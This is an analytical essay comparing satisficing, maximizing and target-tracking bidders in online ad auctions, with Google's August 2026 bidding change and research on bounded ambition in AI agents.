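Google's Smart Bidding Exploration lets advertisers loosen a ROAS target. The advertiser sets a tolerance, between 5% and 30% according to Google's *About Smart Bidding Exploration*, and the bidder works towards a lower target. With a 10% tolerance, a target of 200% becomes 180%, so the bidder may spend about 56 cents per dollar of sales instead of 50.

Google's *Expand your universe of conversions with Smart Bidding Exploration* (2025) gives the example of a mortgage lender who already bids successfully on searches such as "home loan". With a tolerance, the bidder can also bid more often on less obvious searches such as "how to buy a home". In data from one month in spring 2025, campaigns using the feature got on average 19% more conversions, and conversions came from 18% more categories of search. Google's *Bidding and Budgeting Updates to Scale Your Growth* still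 used these figures in 2026. Google's *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* gives a newer figure of 27% more unique converting users in Search campaigns.

These are Google's internal averages, published without matching figures for spending or ROAS, so we can't work out what the extra conversions cost. But Google does tell advertisers to expect a lower return, and says the actual ROAS should be close to the lowered target. Rijo (2026), in *Target ROAS tolerance*, reports that "close" means within about 15%, so a campaign with a 200% target and a 10% tolerance could return 153% and still be in the expected range. The bidder evidently uses the tolerance it is given. A satisficer already returning 200% would have no reason to, since 200% also meets the lowered target of 180%.

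It is a little odd that a maximizer should need the feature. Rijo's explanation is that under a strict target, the software bids only where it already expects to meet the target, so it rarely bids on searches without a history of conversions. Taken literally, this would mean that Google applies the target to each search separately, which is hard to reconcile with the $21 conversions in the simulator. More likely, the bidder has too little data to tell which unusual searches are worth buying. It can find out only by spending the advertiser's money on some that turn out badly, and the tolerance allows for that spending.

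If so, the bidder was failing to buy good conversions because it hadn't identified them. Google says the feature won't be effective when a budget limits the campaign, which makes sense because allowing a lower return does little when the bidder has no money left to spend.

### Aiming at the most and aiming at enough

A satisficer can also miss its target. One with a quota of 19 conversions may get only 17 because it misjudged the competition, and a constrained maximizer in the same market may do the same. Both have then spent $153, an average of $9 per conversion, and both will raise their bids if they get another chance. The shortfall is the same, so we can't use its size to tell them apart.

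But if better software makes conversions cheaper, the quota bidder spends less, while the maximizer buys more of them. Live trials of the two trained bidders give some idea of which happens in practice. In a five-day test on campaigns with a CPA or return limit, GAVE won 3.6% more conversions than the system it was meant to replace and spent 2.0% more, so each conversion cost about 1.5% less. It used the savings to buy more conversions rather than reduce spending. The share of campaigns within their CPA limit also rose, so the extra conversions didn't come from ignoring the limits.

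PRO-Bid's seven-day trial on a large shopping platform raised sales by 7.07% and ROAS by 7.98%, which implies that spending fell by just under 1%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came as higher sales. A bidder with a fixed sales quota would have kept sales level and cut spending by about 7%. The trials can't rule out a quota that was too high for either bidder to reach, but neither system's published design includes one.

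## The target tracker, which gives up cheaper results to stay on target

In their live trials, GAVE and PRO-Bid turned lower costs into more conversions or sales. A target tracker with a tight budget wouldn't do this, because it treats the target as an equality. With a $10 target, it gets one conversion for every $10 of budget, even when the same money could have bought two.

### A target with two sides

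*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025), a book for engineers who build bidding systems, treats cost caps and target CPAs as different problems, though advertisers can easily confuse them. A cost cap is the constrained maximizer's upper limit on average cost. Under a target CPA, the bidder keeps the average "as close as possible" to the set figure.

Chen's formula for target CPA is the constrained maximizer's with one sign changed. The goal and the budget limit stay the same, but the target line becomes

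Σ *p·x* = *T* · Σ *v·x*

Chen points out that when the average cost per conversion is fixed, maximizing conversions is the same as maximizing spending. A bidder with a cost cap can also get more conversions by lowering its average cost.

Chen first writes the target as a band, for example 10% either side. A maximizer would go to whichever edge of the band gave it more conversions, so the band is less of a compromise than it looks. In the example with one conversion for sale at each whole-dollar price, a bidder with a $10 target and a large budget would push its average up to $11 and buy 21 conversions. With only $55, it would hold its average down at $9 and expect about six. Chen then replaces the band with the equality, so the bidder can no longer gain conversions by moving to an edge.

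To hold the average, Chen's bidder keeps a running account of how far it has strayed. If *S* is its spending so far and *N* the conversions it has won, the deviation is

*D* = *S* − *T·N*

Suppose the tracker has bought the ten cheapest conversions for $55. At a $10 target they should have cost $100, so *D* is −$45. A bidder with a cost cap may spend that $45 on more expensive conversions, but the tracker must. For each possible bid, it predicts how far above or below target the cost of its next purchases would be, then picks the highest bid that would return *D* to zero before the campaign ends. Here, buying the nine conversions priced from $11 to $19 would do this exactly. If the tracker has overspent, it looks for a bid that wins conversions at less than $10.

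With an ample budget, the tracker gets the same 19 conversions for $190 as the constrained maximizer, so an advertiser could run either one for years without learning which it was.

### What $55 buys

The two bidders behave differently when the budget runs out before the average cost reaches the target. With a $55 budget and a $10 target, the constrained maximizer lowers its bid to $10 and buys the ten cheapest conversions. Their average cost of $5.50 is too far below the target for the tracker. It can keep to $10 by, for example, still bidding $19 but entering only 29% of the auctions, chosen at random. It then has a 29% chance of winning each of the 19 conversions priced at $19 or less, so it can expect to win 5.5 of them for $55.

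| Budget | Constrained maximizer | Target tracker (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| $55 | 10 conversions at $5.50 | 5.5 conversions at $10 |
| $110 | 14 conversions at $7.50 | 11 conversions at $10 |
| $190 | 19 conversions at $10 | 19 conversions at $10 |
| $380 | 19 conversions at $10 | 19 conversions at $10 |

While its budget binds, the tracker expects *B/T* conversions, the budget divided by the target, whatever the market prices. If every price halved, the maximizer could buy 14 conversions with its $55, but the tracker would still expect 5.5. That number comes from the budget and the target, so doubling the budget would double it. It resembles a quota but doesn't reflect any idea of how many conversions are enough.

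An exact cost target produces stranger results when expensive conversions are scarce. If the market offers only the 12 cheapest, the maximizer buys them all for $78, an average of $6.50. A strict tracker has to turn some down, and the most it can buy at an average of exactly $10 is five, priced from $8 to $12. Chen's bidder can't select individual conversions this way, because it sets one bid and takes everything at or below it. When every bid leaves it under the target, Chen tells it to choose the one that brings the deviation closest to zero. Taken literally, that means bidding $1, because a single $1 conversion leaves a deviation of only $9, while buying all 12 leaves $42. Chen presumably doesn't intend this.

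Chen does warn about the more ordinary case, in which an advertiser sets the target CPA too high. The bidder may then bid aggressively, pay more than the market requires and use up the budget early. This is likely because the algorithm calculates the remaining budget at every step but never uses it to choose a bid. If a cost cap is set too high, it stops constraining the bidder, which then spends the budget as well as it can.

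### Google's change in August 2026

Until August 2026, most of Google's target campaigns behaved like constrained maximizers when their budgets were too small. PPC Land describes a Google sales slide explaining that the system lowered a campaign's bids to stretch its budget, which led to cheaper conversions. A constrained maximizer does the same when only its budget binds. According to the slide, such a campaign "can appear to overachieve" while it misses "high quality demand".

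Google began to change this on 17 August and finished on 27 August, according to a notice quoted in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (Schwartz, 2026). In Google's example, a campaign with a target CPA of $10 has recently been paying $5 per acquisition. After the change, it "will deliver more closely to a $10 actual CPA" unless the advertiser lowers the target.

Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* limits the change to campaigns constrained by their budgets. The change covers Search, Shopping, Travel, Performance Max and Demand Gen campaigns, the last two of which spread ads across several Google services. Hotel and Display campaigns already worked the new way. App, Video reach and Video view campaigns keep the old behaviour.

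Google also promises there that the change won't directly increase spending. That is plausible for campaigns that were already spending their full budgets, but it means they must get fewer conversions, since a $1,000 budget buys 200 conversions at $5 each and only 100 at $10.

Google's June post for developers was more explicit about this than its help pages. Google said target campaigns would focus on the target "rather than maximizing volume by internally lowering bids when budgets become constrained". A bidder with a fixed budget gets more conversions by lowering its bids, so Google was saying that its target campaigns would no longer be constrained maximizers.

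Google says advertisers can lower the target to $5, set it in between, such as at $7, or raise the budget. It recommends Maximize conversions or its value equivalent, which have no target, to those who want "the highest volume of conversions or conversion value" for a set budget. This also suggests that a target campaign doesn't maximize volume or value within its budget, since Google would otherwise have little reason to recommend another strategy.

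### Three weeks of campaign data

The best field evidence so far comes from Smarter Ecommerce (smec), an Austrian company that sells advertising software and manages campaigns for online retailers. smec analysed its own clients' campaigns, and it benefits when retailers feel they need help. According to smec figures reported in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026), the median budget-limited campaign had a return about 20% above its target before the change. Within three weeks, that surplus had almost disappeared.

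For a campaign with a 500% target, that is a fall from 600% to 500%, so every $1,000 of advertising would have brought in $5,000 of sales instead of $6,000.

Rijo notes that Google had promised a gradual adjustment. Mike Ryan, who heads smec's research on online retail, and a colleague concluded that the change had the effect Google announced, but that it happened much faster.

A narrowing gap doesn't prove that the bidding changed, though. The surplus is the difference between the actual return and the target, so an advertiser can close it by raising the target. Google had spent six weeks urging advertisers to do that, with a tool made for it. If enough of smec's clients raised their targets to match their results, the median surplus would shrink even if no bids had changed.

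Click prices are useful evidence here, because resetting a target to match recent results should leave them about the same. *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces smec charts from mid-September in which the median click price for budget-limited campaigns rose and diverged from the price for other campaigns. Rijo reports that one British homeware retailer's average click price rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. If each click had brought in the same sales as before, the retailer's ROAS would have dropped by 37%, about twice the median campaign's loss. Either the retailer had an unusually large surplus to lose, or the more expensive clicks brought in somewhat more sales.

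In the July podcast *Google's Smart Bidding Change*, Ryan and Christian Scharmüller, a managing director at smec, worked out that Google could lower a campaign's return in only two ways if its budget stayed the same. It could buy clicks that were less likely to lead to a good sale, or it could enter more competitive auctions and pay more per click. Scharmüller guessed that Google would prefer the second. The higher click prices in the September charts suggest that he was at least partly right, though they don't rule out some worse clicks as well.

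Google says it didn't change how campaigns with ample budgets bid, but they may be a poor control group because they compete in the same auctions as the budget-limited campaigns. Ryan thinks the budget-limited campaigns had been winning cheap clicks that became available to other advertisers once those campaigns moved to more expensive auctions. If so, the change made clicks cheaper for the control group, and the gap between the two lines overstates how much prices rose for the campaigns Google altered.

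### Predictable budgets and fewer conversions

Many advertisers were furious. Kirk Williams, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns*, asked whether Google was building its system "to literally choose to be dumber when limited by budget". Ryan replied that the old system had been too cautious, keeping to the safest opportunities when it could have entered more auctions that still met the target.

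Ryan's reply seems weaker than the complaint. A bidder that spends $55 on the ten cheapest conversions isn't too cautious, because no other use of the money gets more than ten. It would be too cautious only if it missed other conversions that were just as cheap, and raising the average cost to meet a target is an indirect way to find them. The "high quality demand" on Google's slide has a similar problem. More expensive clicks may well lead to bigger orders, but a ROAS bidder already accounts for order size, so it would have bought those clicks if they were a better use of a small budget.

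Google's main reason is that the old behaviour made budgets hard to change. A campaign that beats its target because its budget is limited will return less per dollar once that budget rises. In the table, when the constrained maximizer's budget goes from $55 to $110, its average cost rises from $5.50 to $7.50, and the four extra conversions cost about $12.50 each. The tracker's average stays at $10, so doubling its budget doubles its conversions. Google calls the old results "confusing", and they probably were for advertisers who had to forecast sales.

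But the tracker doesn't get more conversions than the maximizer at any budget in the table. Its conversions grow in proportion to budget because it gets fewer than the maximizer at small budgets. Ryan, who accepts much of Google's case, said he had seen sales slides in which a budget grew from 200 to 1,000 while ROAS stayed at ten, which he did not find credible given diminishing returns. A tracker can hold ROAS constant over such an increase only if the campaign was already paying more than it had to, or if the market has a lot of equally cheap traffic left.

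Aaron Levy, another practitioner, offered Search Engine Journal a different example in Google's favour. A campaign with a target CPA of $12 is paying $8 per conversion when the advertiser doubles the budget, and the CPA jumps to $16. A constrained maximizer would let the CPA rise from $8 towards $12, but $16 breaks the limit, so a bidder that did this was controlling its costs badly. Google could fix that fault without giving up the $8 conversions at the smaller budget.

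Some advertisers had used the old behaviour on purpose. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Ending Target Overperformance*, freelance campaign manager Joey Bidner said several of his best accounts ran with loose targets. The budget controlled the spending, and the loose target let the software look for cheaper results. Jyll Saskin Gales was unsympathetic, saying that if the target is $10 and the campaign has been achieving $5, "then change your target to $5".

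Her advice works in a steady market. With a target of $5.50 and a budget of $55, the tracker in the example buys the same ten conversions as the maximizer. It works less well when prices change. If every price halves, the tracker still buys ten, while a maximizer with the old $10 target would buy 14. If every price doubles, the tracker can buy only about four conversions at an average of $5.50 and leaves more than half its budget unspent, while the maximizer buys six for $42. Gales's advertiser has to notice each change and reset the target, whereas the loose $10 target works in both markets without adjustment.

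Some businesses also never meant their Google Ads target literally. Ryan described a client that relies on its own sales records. By those records, the campaign only breaks even at the inflated return it had been getting from Google. The client had learned by trial which combination of target and budget gave a tolerable result. Other businesses have no more money to spend, as Scharmüller pointed out, so "raise your budget" is poor advice for them. Julie Friedman Bacchini complained that practically every section of Google's documentation ended with that advice.

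Google offers Maximize conversions to advertisers with fixed budgets, and it works well for the $55 advertiser, buying the same ten conversions that the target campaign used to buy. But it has no limit on cost per conversion, so if the advertiser raises the budget to $300, it will buy 24 conversions at an average of $12.50. In *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient*, Vallaeys calls the lost combination "dual control", in which a budget and a cost limit both apply and the software does the best it can within them. He suggests that advertisers rebuild this control with outside software, though he has a commercial interest in that advice because he runs Optmyzr, which sells tools for managing Google campaigns. Dual control is the textbook autobidding problem with its two limits. For the campaign types that Google changed, neither setting now solves that problem when the budget binds.

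### Why a satisficer would have stayed at $5

By Google's account, a campaign that has been averaging $5 should move close to $10 if the target is $10, move close to $7 if the target is $7, and stay where it is if the target is $5. An average of $5 is acceptable under all three targets, so a satisficer content with any average up to the target has no reason to leave $5. It has no reason to stay either, because satisficing doesn't determine which acceptable option to choose, so the move from $5 to $10 can't refute the satisficing account by itself. But if the bidder's costs follow the target whenever it changes, the bidder is aiming for the target, which a threshold for acceptability doesn't explain. A satisficer with an added rule to pick the acceptable option nearest the target would behave the same way, but the added rule would explain the behavior, and that rule is the definition of a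 tracker.

Whether a tracker is also a constrained maximizer depends partly on how the term is defined. Chen's version maximizes conversions within its limits, one of which is an equality. Ginny Marvin, who speaks for Google Ads to advertisers, describes the new behaviour similarly, as finding "as many conversions as possible" at the set target.

The equality is an unusual limit. A budget rules out plans that the advertiser can't afford, and a cost cap rules out plans that are too expensive per sale. An equality also rules out plans that cost less per sale than the target, so it excludes ten conversions for $55 and allows only 5.5 for the same money. Probably no advertiser would object to getting ten. The tracker is formally a constrained maximizer, but most people who heard it called that would expect it to get the ten conversions.

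Google's software may not explicitly require the average cost to equal the target. Vallaeys lists several changes that would fit the announcement, including treating the target as a "setpoint", like the temperature on a thermostat, and coordinating more closely the two feedback loops that control spending and cost. A simpler possibility is that the bidder now bids as if the budget were ample, and a separate part of the system stops it from spending too much. In the example, that bidder would offer $19, enter some of the auctions and average $10, just as a tracker does. It would be maximizing conversions within its cost target, without trying to make the budget go further.

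smec's other chart fits this explanation quite well. When an ad fails to appear, the cause may be a bid that was too low or a budget that had run out. Under the old system, Schwartz quotes Ryan as saying, most budget-limited campaigns were ironically losing out because of low bids. That pattern has begun to reverse, which is what one would see if bids went up and the budget became the thing that stops them. A strict tracker would produce the same chart, though.

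We could tell the two apart by looking at campaigns that have budget left over and still come in below their target because no more conversions are available. In the market with only 12 conversions, a strict tracker would give up some of the cheap ones to raise its average cost. A bidder that only ignores its budget would buy all 12 and stay at $6.50. Google says it didn't change such campaigns, and Marvin says that campaigns with ample budgets already aim for their target. In July, before the change, smec found that 20% to 25% of its campaigns beat their ROAS target, and the share was the same among campaigns with many conversions. Some of those were presumably short of budget. If many were not, then Google's bidder doesn't give up cheap conversions just to hit its target, and it behaves like a tracker only when its budget is too small.

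### Agents that aim for a set amount

Some AI safety researchers want agents that aim for a chosen level instead of a maximum. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, worry that an agent told to maximize a badly chosen score will take extreme actions to raise it. They replace the score with an "aspiration", a set of acceptable values for one or more quantities. The agent must make the expected totals fall inside that set, and it never combines the quantities into a single number to maximize.

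One of their examples is an agent shopping for exactly ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mixture, at no more than one euro each. The agent has no use for an eleventh piece, however cheap, but is free to pay less than a euro. A target tracker in advertising has a fixed average price instead of a fixed quantity. It buys as many conversions as its budget will cover, but can't pay less than $10 each on average.

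The agent follows its aspiration one step at a time. Before each action, it computes which totals it can still reach, then chooses an action, or a lottery over several, that keeps the expected result inside the acceptable set. After observing the outcome, it sets a new aspiration for the remaining steps. Dima and colleagues prove that this always succeeds if the original aspiration was achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

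An agent here only has to meet its goal in expectation, so one that aspires to 10 apples could toss a coin for either 0 or 20 and still succeed. Chen's bidder instead bases its bids on what it has actually spent and won, and after an unlucky week it tries to make up the difference.

The two differ more in how they choose among acceptable options. Usually, many more plans satisfy an aspiration than maximize a score. Dima and colleagues want to use this slack for safety, by choosing among the acceptable plans with rules that favour conservative behaviour. Chen's bidder also often has several bids that would bring its average back to the target in time, and it takes the highest.

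An aspiration-based bidder told only to average $10 per conversion, within a budget of $55, could aim for any expected number of conversions from zero to 5.5. It could buy nothing, because zero dollars is ten times zero conversions. To get any ads, the advertiser would have to specify how many conversions it wanted.

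## Who is satisfied: advertiser, bidder or platform

In a target-CPA campaign, the advertiser chooses the target, the autobidder turns it into bids, and the platform sells the ad space. The platform is often involved in the bidding too. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) describes markets where the platform supplies the autobidders, predicts what each ad slot is worth to them and writes the auction rules. Any of the three could be a satisficer while the other two maximize.

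### An advertiser who leaves the target alone

Advertisers rarely know what conversions will cost at different volumes, so the easy way to choose a target is to enter a tolerable cost, keep it while the results are acceptable, and change it when they aren't. This is close to Simon's account of choice, in which people's aspirations follow their recent experience.

In the market with one conversion for sale at each whole-dollar price, suppose an advertiser needs ten conversions a week and finds $10 each tolerable. The software buys 19 for $190, so the advertiser leaves the $10 target alone. Then every price doubles, and the software can buy only nine, for $90. The advertiser raises the target to $11 and gets ten for $110. The advertiser settled for a target that worked without looking for the best one. The software maximized throughout, because after prices doubled, nine was the most it could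 buy at a $10 target and ten the most at $11.

The number of conversions the advertiser considers enough may also change. If prices halve for a few months, the software buys 39 conversions a week at the $10 target, and the advertiser may come to think of 39 as normal. When prices go back up, the advertiser can raise the target to $20 to get 39 again, or gradually get used to 19.

However, a target that never changes is weak evidence that the advertiser is a satisficer. Suppose a conversion is worth $10 and the advertiser wants to maximize profit. The best target is $5.50 at the original prices, $6 if they double and $5.25 if they halve. Keeping the target at $5.50 in all three cases would never reduce profit by more than 50 cents. The loss is this small partly because the prices in the example are evenly spaced, but it shows that a maximizing advertiser may also have little reason to change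 the target.

Field data are just as ambiguous. The budget-limited campaigns that beat their ROAS targets before August 2026 may have belonged to advertisers who were satisfied with the results, or to advertisers like Joey Bidner, who deliberately set loose targets.

### From the advertiser's profit to the bidder's target

An advertiser who cares about profit has to translate it into a target, and something can get lost on the way. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *AiAds*, set out the translation for the automated ad system at Baidu, the Chinese search company. They start with the advertiser's profit,

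(*s·r* − CPA) × conversions

where *s* is the value of a sale and *r* is the share of conversions that become sales. The advertiser also requires a return on investment, meaning profit divided by cost, of at least *γ*. Rearranging that requirement gives a limit on cost:

CPA ≤ *s·r* / (1 + *γ*)

Suppose a conversion is a sales lead, one lead in four becomes a sale, and a sale is worth $60. Each lead is then worth $15. If the advertiser requires a 50% return, the target CPA is $10.

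So far the advertiser is a profit maximizer with a cost limit. But Yang and colleagues then conclude that the advertiser's objective is to maximize conversions at or below the target CPA, which doesn't follow. In the example, the software buys 19 leads for $190. They are worth $285, so the profit is $95 and the return is 50%. Stopping at 15 leads would have cost $120 and made a profit of $105, because the last four leads cost $70 and are worth only $60. The advertiser gave 50% as the minimum acceptable return, and the software kept buying leads until the return fell to that minimum.

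Baidu wants its bidder to maximize conversions while minimizing the gap between actual and target CPA, in either direction. Each bid starts as the target CPA multiplied by the predicted conversion rate, and several factors then adjust it. One factor corrects for the usual difference between the bid and the price paid for a click, which brings the average CPA closer to the target.

Another factor comes from a reinforcement learning model, which earns a reward of

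min{15, *T* / |CPA − *T*|}

With a $10 target, an average cost of $9 or $11 earns a reward of 10, and anything between about $9.33 and $10.67 earns the maximum of 15. The formula doesn't include the number of conversions, so this part of the system is a target tracker. It does satisfice in a narrow sense, because getting closer than about 7% to the target earns no extra reward, but this applies only to accuracy and doesn't mean the system has a threshold for enough conversions.

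Yang and colleagues call the objective "all-win" for advertisers, the platform and users. The full system, which also chose searches and designed ads, produced over 56% more conversions and over 47% more revenue for Baidu than manual optimization in a live test. Those figures imply that each conversion cost about 6% less, so many advertisers were probably better off. They may still have made less profit than they would have with software that maximized profit.

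### What higher reserve prices do to bids

These models assume that advertisers have a minimum return in mind, and some field evidence suggests that real buyers do. *Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers* (Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2018) uses an experiment that randomized reserve (minimum) prices on AdX, Google's advertising exchange. Randomizing matters because reserves and bids otherwise tend to rise for the same reasons, such as a more valuable audience.

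In a second-price auction, a buyer that only maximizes profit should bid what the ad space is worth to it, whatever the reserve price. Golrezaei and colleagues found that a significant set of buyers lowered their bids when reserve prices went up. They show that a minimum return-on-investment requirement would explain this.

In the example, a bidder with a $10 target and an ample budget bids $19 and buys 19 conversions. A reserve of $5 raises the price of the four cheapest conversions, adding $10 to the total cost. The cheap conversions now offset less of the cost of the expensive ones, so the bidder stops at 17 conversions for $163, and its highest useful bid falls to $17. An unconstrained profit maximizer that values a conversion at $10 bids $10 with or without the reserve.

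A bidder that wanted only ten conversions at an average of $10 or less wouldn't lower its bid either, because the reserve would raise its bill from $55 to only $65, far below the $100 its target allows. So the buyers who cut their bids were probably already paying as much per conversion as their targets allowed, as a constrained maximizer or a well-funded tracker would.

The experiment shows little more than that. A tight budget has a similar effect, since $55 buys ten conversions without the reserve and nine with it. A profit maximizer with a binding return limit would also cut its bids, just as a value maximizer would.

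It is also unclear whose limit the experiment detected, because the buyer in an exchange is often a bidding agent working for someone else. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, such agents often optimize return on investment (ROI) instead of profit because their interests differ from those of the people they work for. An agent that literally maximized ROI would buy only the single $1 conversion. Yang and colleagues likewise say that maximizing ROI without a constraint isn't sensible, and that advertisers treat ROI as a limit instead.

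Other advertisers seem to need a minimum number of impressions, or ad views, to reach enough people. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports evidence of this from a field experiment at a major publisher, where setting reserve prices raised revenue by 35% compared with having none. This is much more like the minimum set by Simon's satisficer. An advertiser with such a minimum might have to raise its bids when reserves go up, to replace the views it would otherwise lose. But having a minimum doesn't imply that these advertisers would turn down more views at the same price.

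### Telling the software a different number

The target an advertiser enters may not be its real limit. An advertiser who would accept $10 per conversion might enter $8 to influence how rival autobidders behave. Alimohammadi and colleagues show that misreporting a target or a budget can benefit the advertiser in both first-price and second-price auctions.

Li and Tang trace the effect to the second-price rule. Suppose advertiser A enters a lower target and bids less. Advertiser B pays less for the searches where A was the runner-up, so it has money to spare under its own target and bids more elsewhere. That raises advertiser C's costs, so C has to cut its bids, and A pays less wherever C was the runner-up. If that saving is large enough, A can end up with more than it had at the higher target, with every advertiser's software maximizing at every step.

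Whether an advertiser should misreport depends on which outcome it expects, because the same targets can lead to several stable sets of bids. Alimohammadi and colleagues apply a strict test, which an auction passes only if the worst outcome from telling the truth is at least as good as the best outcome from any other report. If an honest target of $10 could bring either 10 or 20 conversions, and a false target of $8 could bring either 8 or 15, the auction fails because the best outcome from the false target (15) is better than the worst from the honest one (10).

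Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, consider a risk-averse advertiser, who compares the worst outcome of each report, and an optimistic one, who compares the best. In this example both prefer to report honestly, because the worst outcome is 10 with an honest report and 8 with a dishonest one, and the best outcomes are 20 and 15. Liaw and Zhu prove that in second-price auctions neither type gains by entering a target below the true one.

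The proof for risk-averse advertisers relies on bids that no real autobidder would make. To show that a lower target can lead to an outcome at least as bad as the worst one under an honest target, it constructs a stable set of bids in which the winner of each search bids infinity, so nobody can outbid it. This is legitimate in theory because the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Liaw and Zhu also prove the result for bidders that use the standard formula, with one multiplier for all searches, but only when there are two advertisers.

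The result doesn't extend to budgets. In the four-search example from Alimohammadi and colleagues, even a risk-averse advertiser would understate its budget, because it is then certain to win more searches than it would in the worst case if it reported its budget truthfully.

Under their strict test, Alimohammadi and colleagues found one case in which advertisers can't gain by misreporting, a first-price auction where every autobidder has to use a single multiplier. But a single multiplier is a poor way to bid in such an auction, so this result depends on autobidders that maximize less well. Alimohammadi and colleagues also expect weaker incentives to misreport when competition for every search is intense.

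Liaw and Zhu leave out targets above the true one, because the software might then spend more per conversion than the advertiser can accept. Some advertisers have nevertheless deliberately set such targets, relying on a tight budget to hold costs down. Whether it is set above or below the true one, the target is a control that the advertiser adjusts to get a result. It may not be the cost at which the advertiser is satisfied, and the software can't detect whether it is.

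### Unused allowance and the platform's revenue

The platform's interest depends on whether advertisers pay as much as their limits allow. Economists measure that amount with liquid welfare, which Aggarwal and colleagues describe as the most revenue a seller could collect if it knew everything about the bidders. For cost targets it is

Σ min{*B*, *T·N*}

added up over all advertisers, where *B* is an advertiser's budget, *T* its target and *N* the conversions it wins. No advertiser within its limits can spend more than its budget or more than *T* per conversion, so revenue can't exceed liquid welfare. The two are equal when every advertiser has reached one of its limits.

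The table applies this to single bidders with a $10 target.

| Bidder | Conversions | Liquid welfare | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer, ample budget | 19 | $190 | $190 |
| Constrained maximizer, $55 budget | 10 | $55 | $55 |
| Target tracker, $55 budget | 5.5 (expected) | $55 | $55 |
| Wants only ten conversions, ample budget | 10 | $100 | $55 |

A bidder that stops at ten spends $45 less than its advertiser would have allowed. A platform that wants revenue therefore has a clear reason to prefer a maximizer or a tracker when the budget is ample, because both use up the allowance.

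When the budget binds, the platform's interest is less direct. The maximizer and the tracker both pay it $55, and liquid welfare doesn't fall when the tracker's advertiser loses conversions, because the budget caps what the advertiser could pay. The platform gains from the tracker only if someone else pays for the ad space it leaves, or if the advertiser responds by raising the budget. So the result gives Google no immediate revenue motive for its August 2026 change within a single budget-limited campaign, though it could have one across the whole market.

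*The Landscape of Auto-Bidding Auctions* (Balseiro, Deng and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about which bidders suit a seller. With value maximizers, a seller can design an auction that collects the highest possible revenue even if it knows only their values or only their targets, but not if it knows neither. It can never do so with profit maximizers.

"Welfare" is a slightly misleading name because the measure values each conversion at the stated target, not at its worth to the advertiser. In the first row, the platform collects all $190 and the advertiser keeps nothing by that measure. If the conversions are leads worth $15 each, the advertiser keeps $95, which the formula omits.

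Revenue can equal liquid welfare and still be well below what the market could produce. According to the survey, liquid welfare in second-price auctions between value maximizers may be as little as half of what the best allocation would give, because the wrong advertisers win some searches. Raising reserve prices doesn't always help. The $5 reserve in the example cuts revenue from $190 to $163, and Golrezaei and colleagues find that the best auctions for similar return-constrained buyers use reduced reserves or even subsidies. But *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (Balseiro, Deng and colleagues, 2021) shows that well-chosen reserves can raise both revenue and total welfare when value maximizers compete.

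Yang and colleagues argue that advertisers move their budgets to whichever media give them more conversions and a better return, so a search engine has to keep its returns competitive. This gives a platform some reason to leave advertisers better off than their targets require. But a platform that maximizes revenue can have the same reason, because it may accept less revenue now to earn more later.

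### A contented advertiser and software that keeps buying

An advertiser who needs ten conversions a week and tolerates an average cost of $10 each is a satisficer by most definitions. But if prices halve, the bidding software buys 39 conversions a week instead of 19, and weekly spending rises from $190 to $390, which roughly doubles the platform's revenue from the campaign. The advertiser may be pleased, or may not notice, since the average cost is still $10.

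The target doesn't specify that ten conversions would be enough. It is fair to say that this advertiser chose $10 because it was good enough, but the software doesn't stop at a good-enough result when it bids to that target.

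## Whether a target-constrained bidder has bounded ambition

Software that keeps buying until a limit stops it has something in common with the hypothetical AI systems that worry safety researchers. Taylor et al. (2016) describe a system instructed to make paperclips, which uses every resource and trick it has to make as many as physically possible. On its help page, Google promises as many conversions as possible. An ad campaign carries far less risk, but the comparison is useful because safety researchers have tried to define when an agent has enough.

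An agent has bounded ambition if it can reach a state in which getting more of its goal would not raise its objective's score. A bidder with 19 conversions has not reached that state if its objective scores 20 conversions higher than 19.

### Four things a designer can limit

A designer can limit an agent's goal, its resources, its actions or its effort. A ceiling of ten conversions limits a bidder's goal, and a $55 budget limits its resources. A program that can only place bids has limited actions. Effort is how hard the agent works to improve its result, for instance by comparing more plans or buying extra clicks to make a tenth conversion more certain.

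Limiting one of these may not limit the others. For example, the maximizer with bounded utility that kept recounting its paperclips had a limited goal but no limit on its effort.

*Task (AI goal)*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, has a similar example. In Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. Because its camera or memory may be faulty, another bucket always makes success slightly more likely, so a broomstick that maximizes expected utility keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

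Arbital's remedy is to give the broomstick a threshold, like the one Armstrong's satisficer has, so that it can accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. The earlier bidder needs ten conversions, buys clicks that convert 4% of the time and sees no results until the end of the month. With Arbital's rule, it could stop after about 390 clicks, when its chance of having at least ten conversions reaches 95%. A bidder that maximizes that chance would still be buying after 500 clicks, when the chance is about 99.6%.

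As with other satisficers, the rule permits the agent to stop but doesn't require it to. Taylor et al. make this point about a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to build satisficing agents. If a system must have a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as it physically can, which would meet the requirement.

AI safety writers who ask for limited ambition usually mean limits on both the goal and effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, about artificial general intelligence that carries out orders of limited scope, says that a finished task should not keep rising in the agent's preferences as the agent spends more effort on it. "As many paperclips as possible" fails this condition, and "as many conversions as possible" fails for the same reason.

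Arbital's *Limited AGI* discusses the separate proposal of restricting an AI's material and cognitive powers, which need not change its goal. It treats task-like goals as a hybrid because they restrict what the AI does by making it want or attempt only a bounded amount.

### Trying hard enough and no harder

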